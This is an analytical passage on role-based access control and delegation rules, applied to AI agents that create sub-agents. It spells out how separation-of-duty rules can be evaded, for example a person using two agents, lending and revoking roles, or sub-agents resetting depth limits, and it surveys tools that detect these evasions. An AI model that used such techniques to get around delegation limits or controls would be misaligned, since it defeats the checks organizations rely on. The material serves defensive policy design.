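The last term is a role range. It contains every role from E1 up to but not including PL1, which the round bracket excludes. The officer can therefore make Bob, a member of the department, a production engineer but not a project lead. She cannot give Charlie, who is outside the department, any role in the project. Ranges save work because the rule automatically covers any role later created inside the range. They also call for care, because the officer can gain control of a new role without anyone deciding that she should.

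Conditions can also keep duties apart:

- can_assign(PSO1, ED ∧ ¬QE1, [PE1, PE1])
- can_assign(PSO1, ED ∧ ¬PE1, [QE1, QE1])

Under these two rules, the officer can make Bob a production engineer or a quality engineer, but not both. But the restriction applies only to her. The department's security officer can give Bob both roles, because his broader rule requires only ED. To bind every administrator, the organization must declare a separate constraint, such as a static separation-of-duty rule. ARBAC97 assumes the software will check that constraint at each administrative action.

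That constraint is also needed because of RRA97. In another of the paper's examples, PSO1 may rearrange the roles between E1 and PL1. If she made PE1 senior to QE1, every production engineer would also become a quality engineer, and can_assign would not stop her because she would not be assigning users to roles. A company that separates Preparer from Approver should therefore watch who can edit the hierarchy as closely as who can assign the roles.

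The rule for removing users is simpler and has no prerequisite. The entry can_revoke(PSO1, [E1, PL1)) lets the officer remove users from E1, PE1 and QE1, no matter who assigned them. Assignments remain in force when the administrator who made them loses her own administrative role. Sandhu and colleagues reason that she made them for the organization's purposes, and that a successor will take over her responsibilities.

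### Rules for delegators

Wang and colleagues control delegation by ordinary users with three kinds of rule:

- can_grant(*cond*, *r*): a user who satisfies *cond* may grant role *r*.
- can_transfer(*cond*, *r*): a user who satisfies *cond* may transfer role *r*.
- can_receive(*cond*, *r*): a user who satisfies *cond* may receive role *r*.

A rule such as can_receive(Clerk ∧ ¬Treasurer, Accountant) lets a Clerk who is not a Treasurer receive the Accountant role. A grant succeeds only if the delegator is a member of the role, satisfies a can_grant rule for it, and chooses a delegatee who satisfies a can_receive rule for it. Transfers work the same way.

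Because the rules for giving and receiving are separate, any permitted delegator can delegate to any permitted delegatee. RDM2000's can_delegate, which Zhang and colleagues partly adapted from ARBAC97, instead covers delegator and delegatee in one rule. In their police example, the entry (RE1, CSO, 1) lets a project reporter delegate that role to a community service officer for one hop, but does not let the officer receive it from just anyone.

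Both schemes allow a delegation that matches any one rule, so adding a strict rule has no effect if the company leaves a looser one in place.

Neither scheme can express the rule that Alice may delegate only to her own agents, because their conditions refer to roles, not to relationships between particular parties. Wang and colleagues' model includes relations such as "is a supervisor of", but only in workflow constraints. A company could extend the delegation rules with a relation that links each agent to the person who operates it.

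### Rules for the check example

With the Assistant role for agents, and Preparer and Approver junior to Treasurer as before, the company might adopt four rules:

1. can_transfer(Treasurer, Treasurer)
2. can_receive(Clerk, Treasurer)
3. can_grant(Treasurer, Preparer)
4. can_receive(Assistant ∧ ¬Approver, Preparer)

The first two come from Wang and colleagues, and the other two are additions for agents.

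| Attempted delegation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice transfers Treasurer to Bob | Allowed | Alice is a Treasurer and Bob is a Clerk |
| Alice grants Treasurer to Bob | Refused | The rules allow only transfers of Treasurer |
| Alice transfers Treasurer to A1 | Refused | A1 is not a Clerk |
| Alice grants Preparer to A1 | Allowed | A1 is an Assistant and not an Approver |
| Alice grants Approver to A2 | Refused | No rule covers Approver |
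| Alice grants Preparer to an agent with a standing Approver account | Refused | The agent fails "not Approver" |
| Alice and Carol each grant Preparer to S | Allowed | A user may receive one role from two delegators |
| A1 grants Preparer to sub-agent A3 | Refused | A1 has the role only on loan |
| Alice grants Preparer to Bob | Refused | Bob is not an Assistant |

The last refusal is probably a mistake, because Alice can delegate her whole job to Bob but not the smaller part of it. The company could fix this by adding can_receive(Clerk, Preparer).

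These rules prevent agents from approving checks, but Alice can still approve a check that A1 prepared for her. Such consequences are easy to miss when reading the rules, so researchers have developed ways to compute which combinations of roles the rules allow users to reach.

### Agents that create agents

When A1 creates a sub-agent, A3, and gives it a role, A1 is doing an administrator's job, because it adds a new party to the system and decides what that party may do. ARBAC97 leaves the creation of users to a central office, which is partly why its prerequisites are useful. The project officer in the engineering example can assign project roles only to members of ED, and she cannot admit anyone to ED. An outsider therefore needs two administrators to get into the project.

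An agent that creates its own delegatees can remove this safeguard. If A1 can create A3, make it an Assistant and delegate the Preparer role to it, then A1 has itself supplied the prerequisite role. Conditions that require a delegatee not to have a certain role are weaker still, because a new agent has no roles and so satisfies all of them. An agent with enough authority could create one sub-agent to prepare checks and another to approve them, and neither would have conflicting roles.

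Commercial software already lets programs create agent identities. In Entra, Microsoft's identity management service, a blueprint is a template for a class of agents. The security company Semperis reports that every blueprint has a built-in permission to create, update and remove agent identities. Microsoft lists agents among the parties that can create these identities, but a person needs a special role to create a blueprint through the administration website. This suggests a workable division of labor where people decide what kinds of agent may exist and software creates the individual agents. A delegation rule could then use the blueprint as its prerequisite, provided agents cannot create or change blueprints. Microsoft also lets organizations give an agent an administrator role, but blocks many of the most powerful ones.

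Coding agents differ in how much control over delegation they leave to the language model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, describes five that can create sub-agents. In Codex CLI, the model decides when to create a sub-agent and what task to give it. In OpenCode, the model chooses from a fixed set of specialists, and the surrounding program determines which tools each may use. OpenCode's arrangement is closer to ARBAC97, because the party that fills a role does not define what the role can do.

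Creating a sub-agent can also bypass the depth limit. If A1 has an administrative role and assigns Preparer to A3, the software records A3 as an original member at depth 0, so A3 could begin a new chain with the full number of hops. The system should therefore treat the creation of a sub-agent as a delegation from its creator and count it as a hop.

Several recent designs limit the depth of delegation. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each child agent has a lower remaining depth than its parent, and an agent whose remaining depth is zero cannot delegate. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes that only the kernel, the trusted core of the system, should create sub-agents with delegated authority. The kernel checks that the child requests less authority than its parent has and enforces a depth limit. Codex CLI also has a maximum depth, at which it turns off the tools for creating sub-agents. These limits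 work only if agents cannot create identities another way, such as by calling the organization's identity service directly.

Recording creation as a delegation also helps avoid a problem with administrative assignment, which can leave roles in place with nobody responsible for them. ARBAC97 lets an administrator's assignments outlast her because somebody will succeed her, but A1 may exist for only a few minutes and have no successor.

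*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the work, give each new agent its own identity and limited permissions, and check the requested permissions against the task. This is sensible protection against a sub-agent that goes wrong. For separation of duty, though, if the orchestrator works for Alice, separate software under rules she cannot change should make the final decision on what her other agents may do, rather than the orchestrator.

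### Rules between types of agent

As Ibrahim and Li point out, agents can discover and interact with other agents while running. An administrator therefore cannot list every permitted pair in advance, but she can write rules for types of agent. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that uses such rules. AgentCap sits between agents and their tools and issues a short-lived token for each tool call that its policy permits. An agent may then delegate some of a token's authority to another agent.

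In the paper's banking policy, a delegation rule lets supervisor agents delegate to worker agents, up to a maximum depth of 3. The rule's "attenuate_only" field requires a worker's token to cover the same action and resource as the supervisor's, and to last no longer and permit no more calls. A rule can also set default limits on the delegatee's behavior. If no rule covers a pair of agent types, the delegation fails, although the two agents may still exchange messages. An agent can also delegate only to its own child within the same session. In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

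| Rule | Who may give authority | Who may receive it | What the rule covers | Further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can_assign (ARBAC97) | Members of an administrative role | Users who meet a condition on their roles | A range of roles | Outside the model |
| can_grant with can_receive | Members of the role who meet a condition | Users who meet a condition on their roles | One role | None |
| can_delegate (RDM2000) | Members of the role or a senior one | Users who meet a condition on their roles | The role and its juniors | Up to a maximum depth |
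| AgentCap's delegation rule | Agents of one type | Child agents of one type | Any token the delegator may pass on | Up to a maximum depth |

AgentCap's rule most resembles can_delegate, but it does not restrict which authority can be delegated. A company using RDM2000 could write a rule for Preparer and none for Approver. Under AgentCap's rule, a supervisor with a token for approving checks could pass it to a worker as easily as one for preparing them. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the approval token away from supervisors by other means.

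AgentCap's rule also tests only the delegatee's type, and cannot include a condition such as "not Approver". A separate rule, deny_combination, covers conflicts by checking whether a newly requested token forms a forbidden combination with those already held in that session. If Alice runs A1 in one session and A2 in another, the check on A2 does not include A1's tokens. Types also have the same weakness as prerequisite roles. If a supervisor can choose its new child's type, the "to" field restricts very little.

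### What the software must know about the delegatee

A condition such as "not Approver" works only if the software checks every role the agent has, including delegated roles, which are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues define their conditions in terms of membership and record delegated roles separately. On a literal reading, an agent that has been delegated Approver still counts as "not Approver", so it could be delegated Preparer as well. RDM2000 avoids this because its conditions and its rule against conflicting roles also cover delegated roles.

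Standing accounts also create gaps, particularly if the company keeps them in a different system from its delegations. Even within one system, an agent's authority may be spread over several records. In Entra, permissions can be set on the agent's own identity, its blueprint or a related object called the blueprint principal, and an agent can inherit some of them (Compass Security, 2026). Checking only the agent's own entry would miss the inherited permissions.

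The software also has to recheck the conditions for delegation when someone's roles change. Suppose Erin is both a Clerk and a Treasurer, so the rule can_receive(Clerk ∧ ¬Treasurer, Accountant) bars her from receiving the Accountant role. She transfers Treasurer to Bob, which makes her eligible, and an Accountant grants her the Accountant role. Then she revokes the transfer and gets Treasurer back. She now holds both Accountant and Treasurer, although the software followed the rules at every step, because Wang and colleagues apply these conditions to grants and transfers but not to revocations.

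ARBAC97 has a similar gap by design. Sandhu and colleagues say that a prerequisite has to be true only when the administrator makes the assignment. If a more senior administrator later gives Bob a conflicting role, he keeps both roles. If a conflict must never occur, the software has to test a constraint after every assignment, delegation and revocation.

### Harmless delegations that strict rules refuse

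Even with perfect information, the company has to apply these rules before it knows what the delegatee will do. Wang and colleagues call this approach static enforcement, compare it with two others, and argue that it is too restrictive. Suppose Alice and Bob must not be able to complete one workflow together, but could do so if Alice lent Bob a certain role. Safe rules must then refuse the loan, even if Bob wants the role only for a different, harmless workflow.

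The check example has this problem within a single workflow. The company is willing to let A1 prepare a check that Carol approves, but not one that Alice approves. Both cases begin with Alice granting Preparer to A1, when nobody may know who will approve the check. Deleting rules 3 and 4 would prevent the acceptable case as well as the unacceptable one. Deleting rules 1 and 2 would also cause a problem if Alice and Carol are the only Treasurers, because Carol could not issue a check alone if Alice fell ill.

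Strict rules can also block legitimate work by accident. In AgentCap's customer-service policy, no agent could get permission to delete a customer record, because the prerequisites for that permission conflicted with the rules on forbidden combinations. Suresh and Gao found the error with a program that analyzes a policy before anyone uses it. They also measured the combined effect of all AgentCap's checks, using tasks from two benchmarks for agent security, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. With no attack under way, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Attacks succeeded much less often; with GPT-5.4, for example, their success rate on AgentDojo fell from 33% to zero. These attacks used malicious text to mislead an agent, so the results do not show how well AgentCap would stop Alice from using two agents to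 evade separation of duty.

A company with enough staff can restrict delegation instead of forbidding it. It can make Preparer and Approver mutually exclusive, stop using the combined Treasurer role, and replace rule 3 with can_grant(Preparer ∧ ¬Approver, Preparer). Then only people who cannot approve checks may delegate the right to prepare them. As long as nobody can delegate Approver and nobody's roles change between the two steps, the person whose right was used to prepare a check cannot be the person who approves it. The drawback is that if Alice is the only Approver and she is ill, no checks go out until an administrator appoints someone else.

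## Testing whether delegation can defeat the rule

A company can check every delegation against its rules and still fail to enforce separation of duty, because an evasion usually combines several actions that the rules allow individually. The known evasions are short and easy to follow in hindsight, but finding one in advance requires a precise statement of which outcomes delegation must not allow and, for a large policy, software to search for violations.

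### Pooling two roles

Some rules require one person with two roles instead of two people. Wang and colleagues describe a sensitive task with steps *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, which require the roles *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>. The constraint ct⟨*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, =⟩ requires the same user to perform both steps, so only a member of both roles can finish the task. Alice is a member of *r*<sub>1</sub> and Bob of *r*<sub>2</sub>. Neither can finish alone, and the constraint stops them from taking one step each. But if Alice delegates *r*<sub>1</sub> to Bob, by grant or by transfer, he can perform both steps.

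If the two roles stand for two kinds of training, Bob now has the permissions of someone trained in both without having completed both. A shared agent makes it even easier to combine the roles, because Agent S could borrow *r*<sub>1</sub> from Alice and *r*<sub>2</sub> from Bob during its ordinary work for them, then perform both steps under one name.

### Lending a role and taking it back

In the check example, Alice and Bob can exploit the rule that lets a Treasurer transfer her role to a Clerk. They want to issue a false check and share the money:

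1. Alice transfers the Treasurer role to Bob, and so loses it.
2. Bob prepares the check.
3. Alice revokes the transfer and is a Treasurer again.
4. Alice approves the check.

The software compares the names on the two steps, Bob and Alice, and accepts the check. Only one of them was a Treasurer at any moment, but both used that membership on the same check. If the company allowed grants, Alice could skip step 3, so restricting Treasurers to transfers makes the pair take one extra action.

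### Alternating two privileges

The third evasion, which needs no accomplice, comes from *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles*, a thesis by Schaad (2003). The thesis uses Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for sequences of states meeting given conditions. Schaad had the tool combine three kinds of action (using an object, delegating a privilege and revoking it) and examined the results.

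The rule in question covers a critical set of privileges, here *auth*<sub>1</sub> and *auth*<sub>2</sub>. Nobody may use an object while holding the whole set. Alice holds both privileges, so at first she cannot use the object at all. She gets around this by leaving one privilege with Bob at a time:

| Alice's action | Privileges she then holds |
|---|---|
| Lends *auth*<sub>2</sub> to Bob | *auth*<sub>1</sub> |
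| Uses the object with *auth*<sub>1</sub> | *auth*<sub>1</sub> |
| Takes *auth*<sub>2</sub> back | Both |
| Lends *auth*<sub>1</sub> to Bob | *auth*<sub>2</sub> |
| Uses the object with *auth*<sub>2</sub> | *auth*<sub>2</sub> |

Bob does nothing and may not notice. The evasion works because the software checks only the privileges Alice holds at the moment of use. An earlier version of the rule prevented the sequence from starting because it prohibited anyone from ever holding the whole set. Schaad revised the looser rule after finding the problem.

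Wang and colleagues point out that most workflow systems in the literature are immune because they record who performed each step, but newer systems for agents may not be. Software that issues short-lived tokens and checks only the ones an agent currently holds would have the same weakness, since the agent could let one token expire before requesting the other. Alice also no longer needs Bob, because one of her own agents can hold the spare privilege.

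### A definition of security

Wang and colleagues propose a general test that covers all three evasions. They write can_complete(*t*, *G*, *D*, *γ*) for the statement that the users in group *G* can together complete task *t*, starting from state *γ*, if only the users in *D* may delegate. The state *γ* is the system before anyone has delegated anything. With *T* as the set of all tasks and *U* as the set of all users, the system is secure with respect to delegation if and only if:

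∀*t* ∈ *T* ∀*G* ⊆ *U*: can_complete(*t*, *G*, *G*, *γ*) ⇒ can_complete(*t*, *G*, ∅, *γ*)

In words, no group may complete, by delegating among themselves, a task that it could not complete without delegation.

This definition is based on the purpose of delegation. If Alice lets Bob act on her behalf, he gains only permissions she already has, and she gains nothing, so together they should be able to do no more than before. In each of the three evasions they can do more, so each system fails.

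The definition allows the ordinary benefits of delegation. When Alice is ill and transfers her role to Bob, Bob and Carol can issue checks, which they could not do before. This is acceptable because their new power came from someone outside the pair. Alice, Bob and Carol as a group have gained no new power, since Alice and Carol could already issue checks.

The definition does not cover collusion that involves no delegation. If Alice and Carol conspire to issue a false check, each using her own role, the system still counts as secure. The definition also assumes that the starting state is sound, so if an administrator has already given one person too much authority, the test compares delegation with a bad baseline.

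### The adversary game

For workflows, Wang and colleagues restate the definition as a game for one player, the adversary:

- **Setup:** The adversary chooses a workflow and a group of users who cannot complete it without delegation. If there is no such choice, the adversary loses.
- **Each round:** The adversary makes any delegations and revocations within the group that the rules allow. The adversary then chooses a step whose predecessors are complete and a member of the group to perform it. If that member lacks the authority, the adversary loses.
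- **End:** After the last step, the adversary wins if the record of who did what violates no constraint.

The system is secure if the adversary can never win. Allowing delegation between steps matters a great deal. If Alice and Bob had to finish delegating before the first step, a transfer would leave only one of them a Treasurer throughout, and they could not issue the check. With a fresh chance to delegate in each round, they win:

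| Round | Delegation | Step | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice transfers Treasurer to Bob | Bob prepares | (Bob, prepare) |
| 2 | Alice revokes the transfer | Alice approves | (Bob, prepare), (Alice, approve) |

The game also determines whether the earlier delegation rules for the check example are good enough. Under the set of four rules, which let Treasurers transfer their role to Clerks and grant Preparer to agents, the adversary can win with Alice and Bob as above. It can also win with Alice and A1, because Alice can grant Preparer to A1 and approve its work.

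Under the stricter alternative, Preparer and Approver are mutually exclusive and nobody can delegate Approver. The adversary then cannot win on this workflow, provided that no agent has either role through a standing account. Any group that issues a check must contain a person who is an Approver in her own right. It must also contain the person whose Preparer role supplied the authority for the first step, because outsiders may not delegate during the game. These are two different people because the roles are mutually exclusive. They could have issued the check without delegation, so the adversary was not allowed to choose that group.

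### One person and two agents

Wang and colleagues wrote about people. What follows applies their definition to agents, which their paper does not discuss.

Suppose the company allows Treasurers to grant their role to agents, and its software counts every agent as a separate user. Take the group *G* = {Alice, A1, A2}:

1. Before any delegation, Alice is the only Treasurer in the group. Both steps need a Treasurer, and two different users must perform them. So can_complete(issue check, *G*, ∅, *γ*) is false.
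2. Alice grants the Treasurer role to A1 and A2. A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it. The constraint holds because A1 ≠ A2. So can_complete(issue check, *G*, *G*, *γ*) is true.
3. The definition requires the second statement to imply the first. It does not, so the system is insecure with respect to delegation.

Nothing in this derivation depends on artificial intelligence, and two Clerks in place of the agents would give the same result. But agents make the evasion easier. Alice can start two agents herself, whereas she would have to recruit two Clerks as accomplices, and either might refuse or report her. Requiring more users makes a human conspiracy much harder to arrange, but it doesn't hinder delegation to agents. If five different users must perform the five steps of a workflow, Alice can delegate to five agents as easily as to two.

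The rule can fail even if Alice is honest. If she mistakes a forged invoice for a real one and tells both agents to process it, the company doesn't get the second opinion it expected.

The result depends on the identity under which the agents act. If A1 and A2 both impersonate Alice, the record lists her as both preparer and approver of the check, and the software blocks it. Impersonation has serious drawbacks, but it preserves this rule. If an administrator instead gave A1 and A2 standing accounts as Treasurers before the test began, the group can issue a check without any delegation, and the definition holds. The company is still no safer, because Alice directs both agents. The test should therefore start with agents that have no roles of their own.

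An agent arguably should not count as a separate user. Ibrahim and Li model delegation on contract law, in which a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it and a third party is entitled to the performance. On that view, A1 and A2 are both performing Alice's duty, so the company has received the work of only one Treasurer when it is entitled to the work of two.

A system can also meet the definition while letting a shared agent perform both steps of a transaction. Suppose agent S prepares a check for Alice and approves it for Carol. The definition allows this because Alice and Carol could have issued the check without S. Yet a single program performed both steps, and perhaps neither woman looked at the check. The definition limits whose authority a group can combine, but it doesn't require two parties to exercise independent judgment. A company that wants this needs an additional rule.

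### Added agents in existing products

Existing products contain agents that multiply their user's authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and tested 13 configurations. For each outcome, it looked for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of participants, human or AI, that can bring about the outcome but would fail if any member dropped out.

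A new agent may become necessary to an outcome, so that more participants must act together, which Chen and colleagues call authority separation. Or it may be able to bring about the outcome alone, which they call authority replication. The agents that Codex and OpenCode create mostly replicate authority. A new Codex assistant has the same permissions as the one that created it. In OpenCode, the main agent could bring about 537 of the outcomes alone, and so could each of its sub-agents, including Explore, whose only job is to look through code.

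Requiring the user's approval did separate authority. In the Codex mode that asks for this approval, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required both the assistant and the user. In the full-access mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 achievable outcomes alone.

This method is good for testing whether an extra agent adds a check or only does more of the work, but less useful for deciding whether a check is independent. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however independent or diligent it is, and they acknowledge this limit. Another Codex mode replaces the user with an AI reviewer, and the count for those 279 outcomes remains two. By the same method, A1 and A2 would form a coalition of two, just as Alice and Carol do. Human reviewers may also be unreliable, since people accept most of the permission requests that coding agents show them.

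*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) looks for pairs of agents in which one influences the other and their separate authority could combine, even if no current workflow connects them. It classes such pairs as possible collusion, and separately reports a single agent that controls its own gate as a separation-of-duty concern. The test would probably flag A1 and A2 as possible collusion. But it doesn't consider who is behind each agent, so it would probably also flag a pair in which Carol's agent approves work by Alice's agent. An auditor would still have to find out which pairs have the same person behind them.

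### Checking one user at a time

Playing the adversary game by hand is practical for two steps and a few rules. For anything larger, an organization needs automated tests. Schaad's *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model* (2001) describes an early one that uses Prolog, a programming language in which one states facts and rules and then queries them.

The example is a check that an accountant prepares, a supervisor signs and a clerk dispatches. Accountant and supervisor are mutually exclusive, and so are accountant and clerk. The program can answer four questions:

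- Does a user have two exclusive roles?
- Has a user activated two exclusive roles at once?
- Has a user acted on the same check through two exclusive roles?
- Do a user's exclusive roles together include every permission that the process needs?

One employee, Jonathan, is both accountant and clerk, so the program reports a conflict on the first question. Schaad then relaxes that rule, as a short-staffed office might, and simulates Jonathan at work. Jonathan activates both roles and later prepares and dispatches the same check, which produces conflicts on the second and third questions. The program reports no conflict on the fourth because Jonathan cannot sign. Then the supervisor, Andreas, delegates his role to Jonathan, who now has all three permissions, and the program reports a conflict on the fourth question too. Schaad concludes that verifying the policy when an administrator sets it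 up is not enough, and that the software must verify it again at every delegation.

Each of the four questions is about one user. If one agent has the accountant role, a second the supervisor role and a third the clerk role, no agent has a conflict, even if all three work for Alice. The program also has the limits of RBDM0. An auditor would have to add new facts to group the agents by source, and the program does not include sub-agents. It also does not model revocation, so it cannot simulate a Treasurer who lends her role and takes it back.

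To resolve the conflict over Jonathan, Schaad suggests that a role consist of a function, such as supervisor, and an official position, such as Group Manager. People could delegate a function only to someone in the same position, so Andreas could no longer delegate to Jonathan, who is a Team Manager. This rule is too strict for agents, because they have no official position and nobody could delegate to them. If the company gave each agent its user's position, the rule would be too loose, because Alice could delegate to both A1 and A2.

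### Which roles a user can reach

ARBAC97's administrative rules raise a related problem. Each can_assign rule may look harmless, but several administrators using their rules in turn might give Bob a role that nobody meant him to have. Role-reachability analysis checks for this. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, by Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, defines the problem as determining whether a group of administrators can eventually assign a given user to a given role.

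In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues let the analyst name users who are trusted not to start any changes. The analysis then checks whether everyone else could bring about the unwanted state, so an organization can see which users it is relying on.

The example is a bank in which nobody may be both a Loan Officer and a Cashier, and moving an employee between those jobs should take at least two administrators. The Employee, Loan Officer and Cashier roles each have their own administrator. If the bank trusts the administrators for Employee and Loan Officer, a Loan Officer cannot become a Cashier without their help. Mutual exclusion blocks the new role until someone removes the old one, and only the Loan Officer administrator can do that. If the bank trusts none of the three administrators, they can together turn a Cashier into a Loan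 Officer.

The problem is hard because there are so many possible role assignments. With three users and ten roles, there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. Jha and colleagues and Sasturkar and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Sasturkar and colleagues relate the problem to planning in AI, where a program searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. Jha and colleagues found two restricted versions that can be solved in polynomial time, one of which covers the scheme in Oracle's database software.

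For a system of agents, the main weakness is again that the question is about a single user. An auditor might ask whether any agent can ever have both the Preparer and Approver roles. Under sensible rules the answer is no, but this is misleading because Alice can defeat the rule with two agents, one in each role. The analysis also doesn't represent a check or who performed which step.

User-to-user delegation also makes the analysis harder. Jha and colleagues assume that the rules under analysis cannot change who is an administrator. A rule that lets Treasurers appoint other Treasurers breaks this assumption, because the people who receive the role can then hand it out. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato explain in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that the assumption greatly simplifies the work, and that without it the only known method had been to track every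 user, which produced too many states for practical tools.

Later tools remove some other limits. ASASP, from the Italian research institute FBK, can certify a policy as safe for a finite but unknown number of users. This is useful when agents create sub-agents, because their number isn't known in advance. In *Cree*, Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara present a tool for role policies with time restrictions, and warn that partly trusted users who are allowed to change the policy might collude. Neither feature by itself identifies when two agents act for the same person.

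### Workflows whose role assignments change

*Static Detection of Collusion Attacks in ARBAC-based Workflow Systems* (Calzavara, Rabitti and colleagues, 2016) is the closest automated counterpart of the adversary game. It analyzes a workflow together with the rules by which users can change one another's roles while the workflow runs. It adapts the definition of Wang and colleagues to require that any group of colluding users who can complete the workflow by changing roles can also complete it without changing any.

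Administrative rules can let colluders assign roles they do not have, which delegation does not allow. In the paper's first example, the same user must perform step *a* and then either *b* or *c*. One user has the role for *a* and a second has the role for *b*, so they cannot finish. But the second user's role lets her assign the role for *c*, which she never had, to the first user, who then performs *a* and *c*.

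Calzavara and colleagues turn the workflow into role-assignment rules so that existing reachability tools can do the search. For each step, they add marker roles that record whether the step may begin, who performed it and whether it is complete. In the check example, a user can receive the marker for approving the check only if she is a Treasurer and lacks the marker for preparing it. A final marker is reachable if the workflow can finish. Their tool, WARBAC, checks whether the group can reach that marker with role changes and, if necessary, whether it can do so without them.

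This analysis would catch Alice if it were given the group {Alice, A1, A2} and a rule that lets a Treasurer assign that role to any agent. Alice starts as the only Treasurer, so the check cannot go out unless roles change. With role changes, A1 can prepare the check and A2 can approve it, so the tool would report the system as insecure.

But an analyst has to choose that group, and small mistakes change the answer. If the analyst enters only A1 and A2, neither starts with a role and nobody in the group can give them one, so the system appears secure. If the analyst adds Carol, she and Alice can issue a check without changing any roles, and the system again appears secure. The tool needs a reliable record of which agents work for whom, and a system that counts agents as ordinary users leaves this out.

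Other gaps matter for agents. The set of users is fixed, so an analyst has to decide beforehand how many sub-agents to include. The workflows cannot contain loops, so they cannot represent an agent that repeats a step until the result is acceptable. The constraints compare the performers' names, not whose authority they used. The assigner keeps their role after an assignment, so an analyst must represent a transfer as a grant.

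Calzavara and colleagues tested WARBAC on 21 examples based on a hospital's policy, with 121 users and workflows of 9 to 12 steps. It gave the right answer in 18 and no answer in three. All three were insecure systems that required the same user to perform two steps. Under that kind of constraint, the method can prove that a system is secure but cannot confirm an attack. The role-pooling evasion relies on such a constraint, so the tool would leave it undecided. When the policy was not simplified first, no example finished within an hour. With every simplification applied, the slowest took about 17 minutes, which is acceptable for reviewing a policy before use but far too slow for deciding on an agent's requests as they arrive.

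Applying the three tests to all four evasions gives a mixed picture:

| Evasion | Schaad's program | Role reachability | Calzavara and colleagues' analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob pools two roles to finish a task alone | Missed, since the roles are not exclusive | Found, if the analyst asks whether Bob can have both | Undecided |
| Alice transfers her role to Bob, then takes it back | Missed, since nobody can revoke | Missed, since Bob is allowed to be a Treasurer | Found, with the transfer represented as a grant |
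| Alice alternates two privileges | Found from the history, if they belong to exclusive roles | Missed, since there is no history | Cannot occur, since the workflow keeps a history |
| A1 prepares and A2 approves, both for Alice | Missed | Missed | Found, if the group is Alice and her agents |

### Testing each person with her agents

Checking every group of users is impractical, because 30 users form about a billion groups. For agents, though, the most important groups are easy to list. An auditor can take each person who may delegate, together with all the agents that work for her, and remove any roles the agents have through standing accounts. The auditor then tests whether this group can complete a workflow that the person could not complete alone. If it can, she can defeat the separation without another person's help.

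The test needs only a few agents. No run of a workflow has more performers than steps, so two interchangeable agents are enough to test the check example. The auditor should add a few more that only hold a role temporarily or pass it on, since the alternating evasion needs one such agent and a delegation chain may need several. Sub-agents belong in the same group as the person at the start of their chain. A shared agent such as S belongs in both Alice's group and Carol's.

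This test would have exposed the flaw in the four delegation rules, because Alice and A1 could issue a check together. It would not find the transfer to Bob, which takes two people, so the auditor should also test pairs of people where the rules let one lend a role to the other. The test also starts before anyone has delegated anything, so it gives no warning if Carol lent S the right to approve checks last week and S now approves a check it prepared for Alice.

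## Enforcing the rule when delegated authority is used

An auditor's test can show that Alice and her agents could evade the two-Treasurer rule, but it does not stop them. Wang and colleagues describe three ways to enforce such a rule. The software can refuse dangerous delegations, examine the participants after the last step, or check at every step whose authority is being used.

### Static enforcement

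Under static enforcement, the company writes its delegation rules so that no permitted delegation can help a group evade a constraint. Wang's dissertation *Access Control Policy Management* (2009), which expands on the paper, gives an example with three steps. Adapted to checks, the example adds a dispatch step that only a Clerk may perform. Alice and Carol are the only Treasurers and Bob is the only Clerk, so issuing a check requires all three people.

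If Clerks may receive the Treasurer role, Alice can prepare a check and lend Bob her role, and Bob can approve and dispatch it. Two people have then done a job that requires three, so the rules must prevent Clerks from receiving the role by grant or transfer. Bob can safely lend the Clerk role to Alice. She and Carol can then finish the check, but Bob took part by lending his role, and the three could have issued the check anyway. By the same reasoning, agents could safely borrow Bob's role in this example but not Alice's or Carol's.

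Static enforcement requires no new software, and the company can verify its rules before anyone uses them. However, safe rules also block some harmless delegations. Wang and colleagues add that delegation rules also serve administrative and practical purposes, so a company may not want to rewrite them for security alone. A set of rules is safe only for particular workflows, so the company has to verify the rules again whenever it adds a new one.

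### Dynamic enforcement

Dynamic enforcement allows the delegations and examines how people used them. It works as follows:

1. The software saves the initial state *γ*, which shows who had which roles before anyone delegated anything.
2. When a workflow instance *X* begins, the software creates an empty list of participants, *U<sub>X</sub>*.
3. When somebody performs a step, the software adds the performer to the list. If the performer needed a borrowed role, it also adds the delegator. A performer who has borrowed the role from several people must specify which loan she is using.
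4. After the last step, the software determines whether the users in *U<sub>X</sub>* could have completed the workflow in *γ* without delegation. If so, it confirms the result. Otherwise, it voids the result and reverses the steps where necessary.

Suppose A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it, both with Alice's role. The list is {A1, A2, Alice}, which contains only one original Treasurer, so the software voids the check. If A2 had borrowed the role from Carol, the list would contain two original Treasurers and the software would confirm the check. The method also catches Alice when she transfers her role to Bob and takes it back, because {Alice, Bob} contains only one original Treasurer.

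The calculation at the end is the workflow satisfaction problem, often called the workflow satisfiability problem. The problem is to decide, given a set of users, a workflow and a state, whether one can assign every step to a user with authority for it without violating any constraint. Wang proves that this is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Part of the proof uses graph coloring, in which connected points of a graph must have different colors. Steps correspond to points, users to colors, and "different users" constraints to connections.

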